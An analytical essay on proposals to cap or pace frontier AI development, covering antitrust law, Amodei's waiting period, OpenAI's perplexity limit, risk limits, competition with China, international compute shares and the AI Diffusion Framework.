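The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture also face single rather than triple damages. These protections would help AI companies that built a shared laboratory for testing models. But the law's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect proprietary information. A training cap is that kind of restriction, so the law firm Holland & Knight describes the protection as partial.

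The Defense Production Act offers an antitrust defence to companies that make voluntary agreements under government supervision. The government used it during the pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies. However, Congress wrote it to prepare the country for emergencies and expand production, so a plan to produce less would be an awkward fit. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue them, but customers and state governments could still sue.

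New legislation would therefore have to say explicitly that developers may agree on a total and on shares of it, and protect them from federal, state and private lawsuits. It should also bar the companies from using the agreement to discuss prices or customers, and require an agency to approve the shares. Without that approval, the four incumbents could leave E with no share, and E could no longer challenge them in court.

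Having the government set the cap itself may be simpler. When EPA divided the CFC limit, the producers had made no agreement that needed an antitrust exemption. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, since US courts generally protect joint petitions to government from antitrust claims, even when the petitioners want less competition.

### Whether the US government already has the power

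AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, though it says some of its proposals may need an act of Congress. A commenter on its blog objected that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and that no statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capability.

This objection is stronger against a total cap than against a short emergency order. Every year, a cap would take valuable rights from some companies and give them to others, and the companies that lost out would sue. EPA won the IGas case partly because Congress had modelled the HFC law on earlier quota programmes, but a first compute quota would have no earlier programme to follow. Congress would be wise to write at least the main allocation rule into the statute.

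Legislation looked more likely by the end of 2026. Business Standard reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterms and that some lawmakers were discussing a dedicated Senate committee on AI. But President Trump opposed broad restrictions, and he can veto bills until January 2029.

### What Amodei proposed in November 2026

Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a rule for pacing frontier development. He regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies and that regulators could block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

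The speed limit is an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. Because the rule limits time, no one would have to allocate quotas, and a newcomer would face the same wait as an incumbent.

The wait would matter most if AI did most of the research. Suppose a company produces a new model every 180 days and each one helps build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 270 days, or less if people and older models kept working during the wait. If automation shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could lengthen it to 120 days, four times as long. But that would still be faster than the original 180-day cycle. This fits a criticism by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who says in Common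 Dreams that the proposed waits are "too fast" and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version in August, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group points out that people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should mind this rule less, because they would expect it to change little. The rule would also give the public access to models before companies used them for research. An auditor would have to decide which uses count as AI research, which raises the same classification problems as exempting safety research from a cap.

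Amodei considered limits on compute for the pacing rule but preferred limits on capability. Under his proposal, the government would block the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he proposes no figures. Better algorithms would not loosen a capability limit as they would a compute cap, but somebody would have to judge what a model can do, if possible before it is trained.

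According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, reject approval of individual models. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approval could become a form of "safety-washing". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator, arguing that incumbents will shape rules written for companies with large legal teams and keep others out. A compute quota would be easier to check than a judgement about danger, but it would give incumbents even more to lobby for.

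It is also unclear how hard Anthropic will push for such a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

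### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific measure of capability in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Averaging this over a large body of text gives the log-perplexity, and then:

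perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code, which is its main test, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50 per cent, but he doesn't know what they will be.

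He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a method to replace reading a model's written reasoning. He does not specify the first limit or a date. He also thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. These improvements would quickly make a fixed compute cap too loose, but they would not change the meaning of a limit on perplexity.

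A developer can measure perplexity throughout a training run and could therefore stop at the limit. Most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model, so regulators could not use them this way. The main weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. For example, letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, and close to it, small reductions may bring large gains in ability, so a small error in the limit could greatly change how capable a model it allows.

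Companies also use different test data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says their scores are not directly comparable. A common test would partly solve this, but once a limit applied, companies would want to score badly on it. A developer could leave out training data that resembled the test, making its model appear further from the limit than it was. Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well, which would make such manipulation harder.

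Altman and Brockman's post supports the same approach in more general terms. They call for limits on how far AI exceeds people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, and say the test for the first threshold should be whether people can monitor the models. They propose no limit on compute and name no government body to enforce the standards. Companies that agreed on a perplexity limit would face the antitrust problem again, although a common ceiling looks less like a cartel than an agreement to divide output does.

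A would have to wait at the limit under a common ceiling while E could catch up, but E would have to buy allowances from A under a grandfathered total cap. Newcomers would therefore have good reason to prefer a limit on capability, if they could afford the training.

### Preparation, a ban, or a limit on risk

The Institute for Progress is more hesitant about slowing down. Fist and Khan wrote *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* in response to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies asked for tools to pace automated AI research. Their institute's plan would move resources away from the riskiest research only after companies crossed a danger threshold. For now, Fist and colleagues mainly recommend measures that would be useful even if the danger never came, such as better verification technology and more disclosure.

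One bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The government would learn more about risk from these reports, but for a quota it would also need to know how much compute each company uses for training each year.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. A ban requires no quotas, so Congress would have to divide up a total amount of compute only if it replaced the pause with limited training.

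AI Futures Project prefers, in principle, to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an irreversible takeover by AI, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example is about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, their combined risk would be:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The combined risk of 42 per cent from three companies is close to the 40 per cent that the group imagines the United States could reach while staying ahead of China, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. All of these numbers are illustrations, and the group calls the monthly limit enormously high. With six companies, the same limit would allow a combined risk of 66 per cent. To keep the total at 42 per cent, the government would have to cut each company's limit by about half. It would then face another form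 of the allocation problem, because each new company would use up part of the risk the country was willing to accept.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level proposed | Whether companies need shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, waiting period | Time | 60 to 90 days | No |
| Amodei, pacing rule | Capability | None yet | No |
| OpenAI, Pachocki | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | None yet | No |
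| OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Capability relative to people | None yet | No |
| Fist and colleagues | Resources for the riskiest research, after a threshold | None yet | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Capability, with a temporary pause | No superintelligence | No |
| AI Futures Project, age of models | Time | 9 months | No |
| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Risk | About 1% a month, as an example | Only if the total risk is fixed |

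### Whether a US cap would help China

The usual objection to any of these limits is that China would keep going. Trump rejected calls to slow down by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. If he is right, even a short delay could be very damaging.

AI Futures Project argues that the United States has time to spare. It estimates the American lead in capability at about 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Freedom Bunker cites a similar estimate by Amodei, who wrote in an essay that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

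If the lead is 6 months, the middle of the group's range, China would need 12 months to make the progress the frontier now makes in 6, so on its own it would advance at about half the frontier's current pace. A US cap that halved American progress would leave the lead roughly unchanged, while a complete halt would let China close it in a year. China's own pace would be a third of the frontier's if the lead is 4 months and two thirds if it is 8. These are rough estimates from people who favour slowing down, and Chinese companies would still have something to copy if the American frontier slowed.

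Epoch AI estimates that five large American companies owned about 14 times as much AI compute at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies together. If the United States froze its use at that level and China's compute grew fivefold a year, as compute for the largest training runs has, China would catch up in about 20 months. If China's compute only doubled each year, catching up would take almost four years. Export controls could therefore determine how long the United States could keep a cap without falling behind. But these estimates cover more than training compute, and they leave out smuggled and rented chips.

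Amodei therefore combines slower development with tighter controls. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips, and The Indian Express lists restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft and distillation among the controls. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would advance the frontier on its own rather than just catch up.

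AI Futures Project also argues that racing may not preserve the American lead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. If China steals each model soon after an American company trains it, faster training gives both countries more capable AI. Slowing capabilities work while quickly improving security could leave the United States further ahead. This depends on companies using the time to improve security, so a government that relied on the argument would have to require security improvements as well as a cap.

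The group's last answer is that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up. That would work only if American intelligence noticed in time and companies had kept buying chips during the cap, so that they could restart quickly.

The objection is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against a modest slowdown or a pause of a few months, particularly if export controls hold. AI Futures Project roughly agrees. It thinks domestic rules can gain at most a year or so unless China independently adopts similar ones, and estimates that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

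### Dividing a total among countries

A treaty would have to settle national shares before any government could divide its share among companies. Suppose all countries together used 100 units of compute last year and agree on a cap of 80. The figures for past use in this table are invented, though they give China a small share, as Epoch AI's estimates do. The population figures are rounded and based on a world of 8.2 billion people.

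| Country | Used last year | Share by past use | Share by population | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 60 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| China | 6 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| India | 1 | 0.8 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| All others | 18 | 14.4 | 48.7 | 31.5 |

Dividing by past use would disrupt existing work least, but China would have to accept a permanent limit of about a twelfth of the American one. If a frontier run needs 20 units, China could not carry out even one without buying allowances. Chinese state media already see pacing as a way to hold China back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to do so through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

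Population shares would reverse the problem. The United States would have 3.3 units and would have to buy 56.7 more to return to 60. At $100 million each, those would cost about $5.7 billion a year, a fraction of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. But the price might be much higher, and sellers might refuse for strategic reasons. China could keep its 13.8 units and buy 6.2 more for a frontier run. The US Senate would also have to approve a treaty that made American companies pay other countries for permission to train.

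Governments would probably negotiate shares according to what each could threaten to do outside the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, is a precedent. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each in total, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited any one battleship to 35,000 tons. Battleships are large and take years to build, which made the limits easy to check.

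The Washington Naval Treaty's tonnage totals held for over a decade, but the navies competed to build cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936. A compute treaty could fail in the same ways. Countries could shift effort to something the treaty doesn't count, such as inference, and a rising power would resent a share based on its position when the treaty began. Regular renegotiation might prevent a withdrawal, but it would give each country a reason to build up its strength before each round.

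Governments could also apply the limits later to late developers, as the Montreal Protocol did for countries with low consumption per person. A ceiling per person suited refrigerants because millions of fridges do about as much harm in one country as in another. But a country can put its whole compute allowance into one model. A ceiling of 0.01 units per million people would allow India about 14.6 units, nearly enough for a frontier run, and Luxembourg less than 0.01. An absolute ceiling of, say, 2 units per country would make more sense.

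A delay would also let total training compute exceed the cap unless the treaty reserved part of the cap for late developers. If 20 late developers each used 2 units on top of the cap of 80, the total would be 120 units. American companies might also move training to those countries, so the treaty would have to count that training against the parent company's home country.

AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to take longer than domestic rules, partly because the United States and China would have to agree on auditors. If they had to act without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips, because neither could quickly verify a less drastic limit. The two governments have begun to talk, and Amodei welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses more optimism about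 domestic regulation than about international restraint, but fairly strong pessimism about both. It adds that governments have significant leverage if they find the political will, because frontier AI depends on one very specific supply chain.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States tried to use that leverage in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited chip exports to most countries but exempted eighteen allies. It did not ask the restricted countries to agree.

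The unit was total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, an engineer multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Each country's limit through 2027 was 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 advanced chips. A country that bought chips twice as fast could have only half as many. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. This avoids much of the argument about which number format a regulator should use.

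The exceptions could be larger than the limit. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year did not count towards it. An approved company from outside the allied group could build capacity equal to up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027, more than six times the ordinary national limit. Companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country could apply for a broader approval, which would let them place up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing in any one country under the limit, and up to a quarter in all such countries together.

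Critics said that this favoured the largest American cloud companies, and it did let larger companies put more chips in each country. A company with 2 million H100s worldwide could put 140,000 in one country, almost three times what all buyers without special status could import there, while a rival with 200,000 could put in only 14,000. The approved companies also had to meet demanding security rules, which are easier for a large company to afford. Yet Microsoft and Oracle both publicly opposed the framework, so they evidently thought the exception did not make up for the framework's drawbacks.

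A compute treaty with exceptions for trusted companies could have the same effect. The security requirements made sense because chips in a poorly guarded data centre are easier to divert. But an allowance set as a percentage of a company's existing capacity gives larger companies more, whether or not they are secure. A fixed allowance for every company that met the security standard would have kept the requirement and helped smaller companies more.

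Nobody can measure how the framework would have affected competition, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. The department said that the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. The countries with limits had objected to their rank as well as to the number of chips. A treaty that divided a total among countries would rank all of them openly, so it could face the same objection.

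A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 also caps the volume of Nvidia H200 chips exported to China, at half of what Nvidia sells to US customers. The rule sets no fixed total, so China's limit rises whenever US customers buy more. In March, officials considered also limiting each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips. The November rule on remote access sets no yearly quantity for any country to divide.
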